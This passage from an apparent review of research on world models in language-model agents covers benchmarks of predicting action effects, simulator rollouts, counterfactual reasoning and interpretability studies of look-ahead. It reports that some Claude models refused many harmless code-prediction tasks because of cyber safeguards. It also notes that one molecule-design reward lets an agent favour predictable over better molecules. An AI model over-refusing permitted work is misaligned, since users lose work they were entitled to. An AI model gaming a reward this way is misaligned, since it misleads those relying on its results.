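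In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B had to answer questions by writing and using a program that encoded the rules of a planning world and listed its reachable states. Its score on questions about effects fell from 76.2 to 13.1 per cent. For questions about reachable facts, the researchers traced most failures to errors in the programs, which often described the wrong world. The programs listed the states correctly for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly. A model can therefore predict the effects of many particular actions without being able to write down the transition function, the general rule that covers them all.

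Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion weights. Proprietary frontier models might do considerably better.

### Current models on simulated software

In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including most current frontier models, on 1,632 tasks from computer systems, business software, games, mathematics and customer-service dialogues. Each task shows the model a record of earlier actions and replies and then a final action. The model must predict the system's reply, which the researchers obtained by executing the action. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 49.57 per cent, ahead of Grok 4.6 at 28.13 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 26.35. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 per cent of the tasks, nearly always because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and the researchers counted refusals as failures.

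These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 59.9 per cent on the text games, because the tasks are different and much longer, and the models must reconstruct the state from the history alone. In one task, the reply depends on a hidden number that changes repeatedly over 720 turns and never appears in the history. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89, and correctly predicted that the system would allow the first request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and wrongly predicted a refusal, although it applied the transition rules correctly to that value. Saban and colleagues read 22 tasks closely and found that the models differed mostly in whether they reconstructed the state correctly.

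The paper's most striking figure is that average success drops to 5.1 per cent when an action also affects objects it does not name. This would suggest a severe weakness in predicting side effects, like the water that fills the cup. But an appendix separates the tasks for which the researchers measured the reach of an action from those for which they assigned it when they designed the task:

| What the action changes | Success, reach measured | Success, reach assigned |
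|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% (552 tasks) | no tasks |
| One named object | 49.2% (18) | 0.7% (15) |
| Several named objects | 36.9% (44) | 0.0% (15) |
| Objects it does not name | 51.9% (24) | 3.9% (953) |

Where the researchers measured reach, success does not fall as reach grows, although some of the groups are very small. The low average comes almost entirely from 945 long audits, in which a model must follow hidden values through hundreds of turns and fails if a single value in its long answer is wrong. The 5.1 per cent therefore mostly measures state tracking over long histories.

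Two of the 20 models were specially trained to predict the replies of environments. Qwen-AgentWorld came 15th with 14.46 per cent, and a model from Patronus AI, the company that made the benchmark, came 19th with 5.21 per cent. These results may be compatible with the finding that trained models beat prompted ones, because such comparisons often test a trained model on the kind of environment it was trained on, as Wu and colleagues did. Saban and colleagues also did not test the two models as they were before the special training, so the training may have helped them without making up for the greater general ability of the leading models.

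Saban and colleagues also used pairs of nearly identical actions when they built the benchmark, and checked that the two actions led to different replies where they should. This is close to the paired test that the text-game data would allow. But the success rates count each task separately, so they do not measure how often a model gets both members of a pair right.

### What a command or program will do

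The largest group of tasks in the benchmark, 526 in all, concerns code. The actions include shell commands, database queries and edits to software projects, and the right prediction often depends on earlier commands. For example, a command to display a file may return the file's text, an error because the file doesn't exist, or an error because an earlier command removed permission to read it. A model that has learned only what usually follows the command will predict the file's text even when the file is missing or unreadable.

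Average success on the code tasks was about 16 per cent, judging by the scores for the other groups and for the whole benchmark. Refusals lowered this figure. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 295 of the 526 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 declined 374. A request to predict the output of a system command can look like preparation for an attack, even when the command is harmless.

The computer-code problems in StateBench also require predicting what a program will do when it runs, but they are difficult because they involve long sequences of changes. Predicting a program's result requires both knowing what each line does and tracking what all the earlier lines have done. Knowing what each line does is the easier part when the instructions are short and common.

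Code is also where a model's own actions most resemble those in the tests. A coding agent could in principle make the prediction the benchmark tests before it runs a command. In the benchmark, though, the researchers choose the final command, so the model does not have to decide whether to run it.

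## Chains of predicted steps and alternative actions

An agent can't observe where its plan would lead before it acts, so to look several actions ahead it needs a rollout, which is a chain of predicted states. Each prediction is based on the previous predicted state, including any errors in it.

### How errors build up

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability p, the steps fail independently, and no later step cancels an error. A chain of n steps is then entirely correct with probability pⁿ:

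| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 21% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |

In 2024, GPT-4 scored 59.9 per cent at predicting text-game transitions that changed the state. At that accuracy, it would almost never predict every step of a ten-step plan correctly.

The formula is often too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster in certain worlds or kinds of action. A simulator that is always right in nine worlds out of ten, and right half the time in the tenth, has an average accuracy of 95 per cent, but it gets about 90 per cent of ten-step chains right, not the 60 per cent the formula gives. Errors can also cancel. If a simulator fails to predict that the tap fills Mara's cup, and she then empties the cup, the predicted state is correct again. Some errors, such as a wrong colour for the cup, don't affect the plan.

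The estimate can also be too optimistic. A long rollout may reach situations unlike those in which researchers measured p, where accuracy may be lower. After an error, the simulator may continue from an impossible state, such as a door that is both locked and open. This doesn't change the chance of a perfect rollout, because the chain already contains an error, but it can make the final state much less accurate.

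Errors don't build up in this way if the simulator receives the true observation after each step, because every prediction then starts from a correct history. A simulator with 95 per cent accuracy gets 9.5 of ten steps right on average. Most single-step tests work this way, so they can't show how errors build up. A coding agent also receives true observations when it runs commands and reads their output, but it has to rely on its own predictions while it is still deciding on a plan.

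### Closed worlds and an online shop

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to act as simulators, using records of GPT-4o acting in text environments. Three of these environments are closed worlds with fixed rules, namely ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments) and TextWorld (a text game). WebShop, a simulated online shop, is more open because a search can return many different products.

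To test whole rollouts, the researchers let seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempt tasks inside the simulator. They then replayed each agent's actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. These are the results for the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the agents:

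| Environment | Single steps exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success of replayed actions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In TextWorld, predictions were exactly right 70.6 per cent of the time per step. The formula therefore gives only a 3 per cent chance that a ten-step chain is right, yet more than nine in ten of the action sequences worked. A prediction counts as exactly right only if its wording matches, although several descriptions can fit the same state. An agent can also often succeed despite a wrong detail.

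Li and colleagues' consistency ratio can exceed 1, so it is not the fraction of simulated successes that also succeed in reality, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes it. A high ratio can therefore hide errors in both directions. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task in the simulator, but only 69.4 per cent of its action sequences worked in the real game. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45.6 per cent of tasks in the simulator, but 58.0 per cent of its action sequences worked in reality, so the simulator must have wrongly reported some of them as failures.

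The ratio is low in WebShop because no general rule determines which products a search will return. The simulator has to invent them, and the agent may then plan around a product that the shop doesn't sell. When the researchers started the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator lacked information about the state of the shop, rather than knowledge of what a click does.

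Two further tests examined unfamiliar conditions. In ALFWorld, agents' success in the simulator stayed close to their real success even in new types of room, so the simulator had not just memorised the layouts. Unfamiliar behaviour was harder to simulate. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose actions resembled the training data less. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81, but the ratio did not change for GPT-4.1 and fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

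The rollouts used only trained simulators. Without such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77.0 per cent of single ALFWorld steps exactly after three worked examples, which by the formula would leave about 7 per cent of ten-step chains fully correct. For longer chains, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a study of computer-use tasks by Mei and colleagues, in which models scored above 75 per cent at identifying the next state but rarely above 65 per cent at planning a full procedure. These two scores probably measure different abilities and can't show how fast errors accumulate, since at 75 per cent per step, accuracy would already fall to 42 per cent after three steps. The survey nevertheless infers from them that errors compound rapidly. Better evidence comes from rollouts supported by retrieved tutorials, which remained useful for up to three steps and then deteriorated.

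The survey also describes how similarity to the true state can be a misleading measure of a prediction's quality. A predicted web page may match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent is looking for. A prediction with quite different wording is more useful for planning if it leads the agent to the right click.

A simulator whose errors build up over long chains can still help with a single step. In WebShop, paying ends the attempt and cannot be undone. Li and colleagues had agents shop in the real environment but simulate the checkout before paying, and pay only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two of these checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 32.4 per cent and GPT-4-turbo's from 17.7 to 33.3. More checks did not always help, and GPT-4-turbo reached only 25.6 per cent with up to fifty. The procedure predicts the outcome of paying but not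 of continuing to shop, so it doesn't compare the two.

### When the simulator has to search for the state

WebShop's missing products are an example of a general problem. A company's computer system may contain millions of files, records and settings, far more than fits in a prompt. Someone has to choose which to include, usually before knowing which ones matter for a given action.

Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, let the simulator look for this information itself. Suppose an agent considers changing a customer's order. The simulator predicts the system's reply as follows:

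1. It reads the customer's record in the real system, which shows the relevant account.
2. It looks up the account, which shows the policy that applies, and then finds an exception in that policy.
3. It predicts the reply from this evidence, and can run a short program to construct a long or exactly formatted output.

The simulator can read from the real system but can't change it, so it can explore many plans without side effects. In the experiments, it could take at most six reading steps per prediction.

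A simulator can need far fewer reads if it chooses each item after reading the previous one. Suppose the relevant fact lies at the end of D look-ups, and each look-up reveals which of K items to read next. A simulator that chooses as it goes needs at most D + 1 reads. If it must choose all its reads in advance, there are K^D possible paths, and it needs at least (1 − δ − 1/β)K^D reads to keep its error rate at or below δ, where β is the length of the relevant fact in bits. With ten items at each of three look-ups, a 20-bit fact and an error rate of 5 per cent, that is at most 4 reads compared with at least 900. This comparison assumes a worst case in which nothing indicates the right path, whereas real file and folder names usually give some clues.

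A simulator that can read the real system still has to track state, because simulated actions don't change that system. If the plan deletes a file at its second step, the file will still be there when the simulator checks at the fifth, so the simulator has to account for the earlier deletion. Access to the real system therefore prevents errors about things the plan doesn't change, but errors about things it does change can still build up.

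Li and colleagues tested the method on customer-service tasks (τ-bench), everyday apps (AppWorld) and office software (OfficeBench). A model produced up to 16 complete plans with simulated replies, judged which was best, and had that plan tested in the real environment. One comparison method put a description of the environment into the prompt and predicted each reply in a single attempt. Another used Qwen-AgentWorld, the trained simulator that came 15th in GlobeBench. The table gives real success rates for plans by Qwen3.5-35B, with one plan and with 16 to choose from:

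| Simulator | Retail service: 1 / 16 plans | AppWorld level 3: 1 / 16 plans | Three office apps: 1 / 16 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 7.0% / 14.0% | 1.6% / 6.2% | 2.7% / 7.1% |
| Trained simulator | 36.8% / 62.3% | 7.4% / 13.2% | 14.3% / 33.0% |
| Simulator that searches | 63.2% / 79.8% | 13.6% / 33.3% | 21.4% / 42.0% |

Across all tasks and the three models that served as agents, the simulator that searches outperformed the one with a fixed description by 35 percentage points with a single plan and by 44 with 16 plans. Most of its advantage therefore did not depend on choosing among plans. With one plan, the agent benefits because it receives more accurate replies while it works the plan out. Better selection among plans can account for only the additional 9 points.

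Some of the accuracy also comes from steps that need little prediction. If the agent proposes to look up an order, the simulator can look it up in the real system and return the result, as long as no earlier simulated action has changed the order. The scores don't separate these lookups from steps that change something, so they are clearer evidence that access to the facts helps than that the simulator can predict effects.

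### Ranking actions from the same state

To test whether a system can compare alternatives, researchers would have it predict T(s, a) for several candidate actions from one state s, and rank the predicted results. They would then carry out every action from s and compare that ranking with the ranking of the actual results. A system can fail this test even if each prediction is accurate. If four actions lead to true scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, a system that predicts 0.915 for all of them is within 2 per cent every time, but its predictions don't identify the best action. A system that predicts every score 0.2 too low still ranks the actions perfectly.

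Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this test in *MLE-World*. They study agents that write programs to solve machine-learning problems. Running such a program can take hours, so they use a simulator to predict the outcome beforehand. The simulator, also called MLE-World, is a model with 4 billion weights trained on the code and results of about 497,000 earlier programs. Its input is a new program, a summary of the data, a list of installed software and the time limit. It predicts the text the program would print, including any error message, and the program's validation score, which measures how well the program solves the problem on data set aside for checking.

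The test used 1,700 new programs for the same 17 problems as in training:

| Method | Printed output | Type of error, if any | Score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Copying the result of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Typical result for the problem | none | 34.2% | 55.2% |

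Another language model decided whether the printed outputs matched in substance, and it agreed with human labels in 96.7 per cent of 120 cases.

The two copying methods use no model, so they help show what MLE-World has learned. Knowing the typical score for a problem is enough to get more than half of the scores right, which largely explains why the prompted models, without that knowledge, predicted scores so badly. MLE-World's large lead on errors is better evidence that it predicts what a particular program will do, because changing one line can make a working program crash. It identified every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but correctly predicted the output of only 46.1 per cent of programs that ran out of time or were interrupted. On three problems that were not in its training data, its accuracy on printed output was 53.3 per cent, against 42.1 for DeepSeek, so most of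 its lead depends on experience with the same problems.

Ko and colleagues then used the predictions to choose between programs. At 150 points in earlier searches, a language model received four candidate programs and compared them in pairs until one was left. The winning programs reached an average percentile of 13.0 among human competitors when the model saw only the code, and 15.4 when it also saw the predicted outputs. The gain is small, and it reflects only the winner's quality, not whether the model ranked the other three correctly. When the model instead wrote a new program combining ideas from the four, the predictions raised the average percentile from 14.0 to 20.6.

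In full 12-hour searches, an agent without the simulator reached an average percentile of 45.4. When the simulator predicted the scores of four candidates at each step and the agent ran only the best one, the average rose to 50.2. The gain of 4.8 points has a standard error of 3.3, so it could be due to chance. Part of any benefit comes from avoiding failures, since agents with the simulator spent less time on programs that crashed or ran out of time. Only 41 per cent of the training programs had finished normally, and recognising a program that will crash is much easier than deciding which of two working programs is better.

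The best result in these searches, 52.1, came from a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted improvement. It chooses the program with the largest v + βu, where v is the predicted improvement, u is the probability that the predicted type of outcome is wrong, and β is a weight, here 0.5. A promising program can therefore still run even if the simulator underrates it. The bonus resembles the novelty term in expected free energy, which also favours actions from which an agent would learn. However, u measures only uncertainty about the outcome, not how much the agent would learn by resolving it.

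An agent can also use the uncertainty to decide when to check a prediction against reality. Ko and colleagues had agents run the chosen program if the simulator's confidence was low or the predicted score was a new best, and otherwise rely on the prediction. This reduced the time spent running programs by 30 to 40 per cent, depending on the search method, without a clear loss in quality. The approach is a practical compromise between a pure rollout and true feedback at every step, because it collects true observations where errors are most likely.

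MLE-World predicts the outcome for one program at a time and, like the simulator of the sink, does not compare the alternatives itself. Either a few lines of ordinary code pick the largest number, or another language model reads the predictions and compares them.

### What would have happened instead

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls the role of these simulators "explicitly counterfactual" because they predict what would change if an agent took a certain action. Researchers who study causation usually reserve "counterfactual" for a stricter question about what would have happened after a different action, given what was observed after the action taken.

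For example, imagined cold and hot taps share a water supply that is off one day in five. The cold tap's valve also sticks one day in ten, independently of the supply, but the hot tap's valve never sticks. Before anyone touches a tap, the chance that the hot tap will fill Mara's cup is 80 per cent. This is an interventional prediction, which gives the result of an action without using evidence from another attempt.

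Now suppose that Mara has tried the cold tap and no water came out. Would the hot tap have filled the cup? The answer takes three steps:

1. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances from what happened. The supply is off on 20 per cent of days, and on another 8 per cent only the cold valve is stuck. Given that no water came, the chance that the supply was on is 8/28, or about 29 per cent.
2. Intervention replaces the cold tap with the hot tap and leaves the hidden circumstances as they were.
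3. Prediction works out the result, which is a 29 per cent chance of a full cup.

In symbols, let u stand for the hidden circumstances, a for the action taken, o for what was observed and a′ for the alternative action. The interventional answer is Σ p(u) p(s′ | a′, u), and the counterfactual answer is Σ p(u | a, o) p(s′ | a′, u), both summed over u. Only the second uses the evidence about u. *World Models* stresses that the real and imagined courses of events must share the same inferred hidden state, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the action with a change of circumstances. The survey adds that the accuracy of the answer is limited by the accuracy of this inference. In the example, the observation does not show whether the supply or the valve was at fault, so even a perfect reasoner would remain uncertain.

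*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the counterfactual answers must average to the interventional answer. If Mara tries the cold tap every day, water comes out on 72 per cent of days, and on those days the hot tap would certainly have worked. On the other 28 per cent, the hot tap would have worked with probability 8/28. The average is 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 8/28 = 0.80, which is the interventional answer.

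If nothing relevant is hidden, the interventional and counterfactual questions have the same answer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that earlier tests of language models often overlooked this, so questions like "what if X had happened instead?" required only interventional reasoning. In Othello, for example, the rules determine the board after a different move, whatever happened after the move actually played. Predicting how a particular chess opponent would have replied to a different move does require counterfactual reasoning, because the opponent's actual moves are evidence of their skill.

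None of the simulators described here has to answer the stricter question of what would have happened in the same situation if the action had been different. In MLE-World, for example, agents often revise a program that has just failed. The failure may reveal something about the data that the summary left out, which would help determine whether the revised version would have worked. But MLE-World receives only the new program and its setting, without the record of earlier attempts. In GlobeBench, GPT-6 Astra did infer a hidden number from a long history, which resembles abduction, but it used the number to predict the effect of a new action, not to replay an old situation with a different action.

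Active inference mostly requires predicting what each available policy would lead to. An agent doesn't need to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently in the past, although doing so might help it learn.

Two studies test the stricter ability directly. *Executable Counterfactuals* uses code to make all three steps explicit. Researchers can run a program again with the same hidden input and a different visible one to get the true answer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses artificial data in which an outcome y depends on a quantity x and on noise. Suppose that y = 3x + u, where the noise u averages zero, and that a model has observed x = 2 and y = 7. The noise in that case was 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 16, but the best prediction for a new case with x = 5 is 15. A model that has learned only the general relationship will answer 15, so researchers can tell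 from the answer whether the model used the observed case.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* applies the same reasoning to a model's own actions. It estimates what an agent would have done in a different situation, given what it did in the original one. The usual method infers the random noise that led the model to pick each token, but that noise is tied to individual tokens, which may have quite different meanings in the new situation. The proposed method instead infers the noise behind the choice of a meaningful action, such as accepting or refusing an offer. People studying the agent do this calculation, so the agent itself does not have to represent any of the alternatives.

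## Whether predicted consequences guide what a model does

In the studies of simulators, a researcher or a program asks the model for a prediction, and something other than the model, such as a few lines of code, uses it to choose an action. A model that acts by itself isn't asked for a prediction. It may issue a command without first working out what the command would do, even if it could predict the effect when asked.

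### Acting well from habit

Suppose a kitchen robot learns to fill cups by trial and error. Whenever a cup ends up full, training makes the actions that led there more likely in similar situations. After enough trials, the robot turns upside-down cups over, puts them under the tap and runs the water. Past outcomes shaped its weights, but when it encounters an empty cup, it only has to produce the action those weights favour, which it can do without representing a full cup before the water runs.

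In model-free control, an agent acts from learned habits without consulting a model of the world. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, contrast this with model-based control, in which an agent consults such a model when choosing. A model-free agent may even have learned its habits in a simulator that it no longer uses.

Either habit or predicting consequences could produce good performance in familiar situations. A more telling test changes only what an action leads to. If someone tells the robot that the tap now delivers bleach, a robot that predicts a cup of bleach will stop using the tap, while one acting purely from habit will continue until new training weakens the habit. This test is less decisive for language models because they have been trained on so many warnings about bleach that a learned association between the word and refusal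 could produce the same behaviour.

### Recovering a transition function from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains enough information to work out how its environment behaves. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function, not just a record of its current state. They do not require the agent to store this model in any particular place or form.

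The environment in the proof has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always picks the same action given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in a sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

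The recovery procedure treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a tap fills an empty cup with unknown probability p each time someone turns it on.

1. The researcher gives the agent an either-or goal: in ten attempts, fill the cup at most r times, or fill it more than r times.
2. The agent can't influence the tap, so the best it can do is pursue the likelier alternative. The procedure sets up the goals so that the agent's actions reveal which one it is pursuing.
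3. The researcher repeats this for each r from 0 to 10 and notes where the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

If p is 0.7, the chance of more than six fillings is 65 per cent and the chance of more than seven is 38 per cent, so an ideal agent switches at r = 7. It would switch at the same point for any p between about 0.65 and 0.74. Ten attempts therefore narrow p to a range of about nine percentage points, and a hundred would narrow it to about one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields the whole transition function.

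For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With p = 0.7, a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065. The same bound holds at depth 1,001 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model in this sense if its goals are deep enough. For a rare event with p = 0.01, however, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is more than p itself, so the agent's policy may be the same as if the event were impossible.

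The result also does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption behind the bound. A simplified procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

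### Recoverable, represented or consulted

A policy is the complete set of choices an agent would make for every goal and history. A programmer who knows the tap's probability, p, could work out the best choice in every case, write the answers into a table and discard the calculations. A device that looks up its actions in this table satisfies the theorem, and a researcher could recover p from its bets. But no entry in the table contains p, and the device makes no predictions when it looks up an action. According to Richens and colleagues, their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

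They also argue that any sufficiently capable agent must encode the model in its activations, because its choices depend on them. This holds for the activations across all goals taken together. While the agent handles one goal, its activations need only encode enough to make that one choice, for instance that more than five fillings are likelier than five or fewer. A probe applied during a single choice might therefore not find p.

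A stronger conclusion requires the further premise that a real network has far fewer weights than the table has entries. The network must then produce its answers in a more compact way. A stored transition function and a planning method would be compact enough, but so might a large collection of local rules, which Othello-GPT seems to use to work out the state of the board.

The theorem's assumptions also fit language models poorly. An agent that works with files or customers rarely sees the full state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result toward such cases. Basic next-token training gives the network no goals, so the theorem applies at most to agents that developers have trained further or that have learned from text how to pursue goals.

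Richens and colleagues present their result as support for active inference and for theories of consciousness that assume agents have world models. The result supports that assumption for capable agents. But active inference also requires an agent to compare policies, which the device with the table never does. Evidence that a network compares policies has to come from examining its internals.

### A future move inside a chess network

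The most detailed internal evidence comes from a chess network rather than a language model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine uses a separate program to search through lines of play. The researchers removed that program and studied the network alone, which reads a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Its designers had trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version, so its training rewarded it for finding moves that look-ahead would find. The network receives the current board as input, so it does not need to track the board itself.

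The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. To test whether Leela's choice of first move depends on later moves, such as the rook move here, they made a copy of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece. The change altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the copy.

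Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, caused an unusually large drop in the probability of the correct first move. At the tenth layer, the average effect would cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers found the square with the largest effect in each puzzle among the rest, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination. The average effect there was less than a third as large on the same logarithmic scale.

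Jenner and colleagues traced part of the route by which this information reaches the first move. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Other heads attend along the lines on which a rook, bishop or knight can move. Blocking what these heads pick up from the third move's destination had an effect at least that large in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe correctly identified where the third move would land in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the model.

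The experiments show that a possible later move influences the network's choice of its current one, but not that the network represents the whole position after each move. It might have learned that a knight sacrifice on one square and a rook check on another go together, as a strong player recognises a familiar mating pattern. The results of blocking the rook, bishop and knight heads count somewhat against this, since the network's choice apparently depends on what the moved piece could reach from its new square. The puzzles are also a special selection. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the others.

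Every intervention concerned the best line of play, so the study shows Leela planning only one future. Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test whether it compares several. Cruz (2025) continued their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports that the network considers alternative sequences of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from position to position. This is closer to evidence of comparison, but showing that the comparison guides play would also require that editing one of these lines changes the chosen move.

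A model can also predict consequences without the prediction determining its action. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but something else determines the move. It concludes that learned priors, in effect the network's habits about which moves tend to be good, override the look-ahead.

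### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known case in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers decomposed the activations into features, much as sparse autoencoders do. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

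They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", although that does not rhyme. The model changed the earlier words to fit the new ending, so the feature did more than make one word more likely at the end of the line.

In this experiment, unlike in most studies of described actions, the future event is the model's own output. Two candidate words were active at once, and when the researchers removed one, the model used the other. But the experiment does not show that the model worked out how good each line would be and chose on that basis. Both words might have become active only because they rhyme, and the model might have used whichever was more strongly active. The order also differs from active inference, where an agent starts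 from possible actions and predicts where they lead. Claude seems to have settled on an ending first and then found words that reach it, which is closer to holding a goal. The poem also consists only of the model's own words, so no environment could make the plan turn out differently.

### Training a model to predict what its own actions do

Another way to test the link between prediction and choice is to train a model to predict better and see whether it then acts better. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes such an experiment with the household tasks of ALFWorld and the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. The researchers recorded what followed each action a model took. They then gave the model the history and the action and had it reason about the result and predict it. A separate model converted the predicted and actual results into vectors, and the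 researchers rewarded the prediction if the two vectors were close enough. At this stage, they gave no reward for completing the tasks.

| Before and after this training | ALFWorld (Qwen2.5-7B) | τ²-Bench (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, by the training measure | 16.8% → 76.2% | 18.9% → 73.8% |
| Correct predictions, by human judges | 11% → 67% | 13% → 61% |
| Tasks completed | 13.0% → 32.6% | 31.9% → 38.8% |

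The human judges did not know which model had written a prediction, and accepted it only if it contained everything that mattered for the task. Their verdicts rule out that the models had merely learned to satisfy the vector comparison. A control experiment used the same data and amount of training but rewarded only well-formed answers. Task success rose to just 15.1 per cent in ALFWorld and 32.2 per cent in τ²-Bench, so most of the improvement came from learning to predict.

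After models were trained to predict the effects of actions, the share of invalid tool calls in τ²-Bench fell from 24.9 to 8.8 per cent, and the share of invalid or inefficient actions in ALFWorld fell from 59.3 to 39.5 per cent. This is good evidence that learning about consequences improves later choices, but it does not show that the trained models predict consequences while they choose. A model that has often had to predict an error message may just have learned to avoid the actions that cause it. In ALFWorld, the success rate was 32.6 per cent after prediction training alone, 81.0 per cent after training on task success alone, and 87.9 per cent after prediction training followed by training on task success.

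The form of the training also mattered. When the researchers trained the models to reproduce the next state word for word, without any reasoning, success in ALFWorld dropped from 13.0 to 2.8 per cent. Learning to write out consequences can therefore make a model worse at acting. Researchers could test whether predictions guide the successful models by altering a predicted outcome in the reasoning trace and checking whether the chosen action changes.

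In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) have an agent design molecules that should score well on five properties, and require it to predict all five values before it submits a molecule for evaluation. The reward for a step is (1 − α)s + α(1 − D), where s is the molecule's score, D is the size of the prediction error and α sets the weight of prediction. With 3,000 evaluations allowed, the best molecules averaged 4.39, compared with 4.21 for the strongest of six other methods, though the results of repeated runs overlap.

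This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting, because the agent also differs from the systems it is compared with in its tools, training and search method. Li and colleagues report that predicting adds to the gains from larger models and from repeated refinement. However, an agent can also increase its reward by choosing a more predictable molecule over a better one. With α at 0.5, a molecule with a score of 0.6 and a perfect prediction gets a reward of 0.8, while a molecule with a score of 0.8 and a prediction error of 0.5 gets only 0.65.

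### A simulator that agents rarely use well

If weak predictions were all that held agents back, perfect ones should help them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that process both text and images a chance to try actions out before taking them. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. These are results for five of the models, averaged over the tasks:

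| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |

Of the nine models, only the two from the GPT-5 family improved on average, and six got worse. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. Agents often planned again after each simulation without making progress, and many used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents instead propose several possibilities, simulate each and pick the one that fits best.

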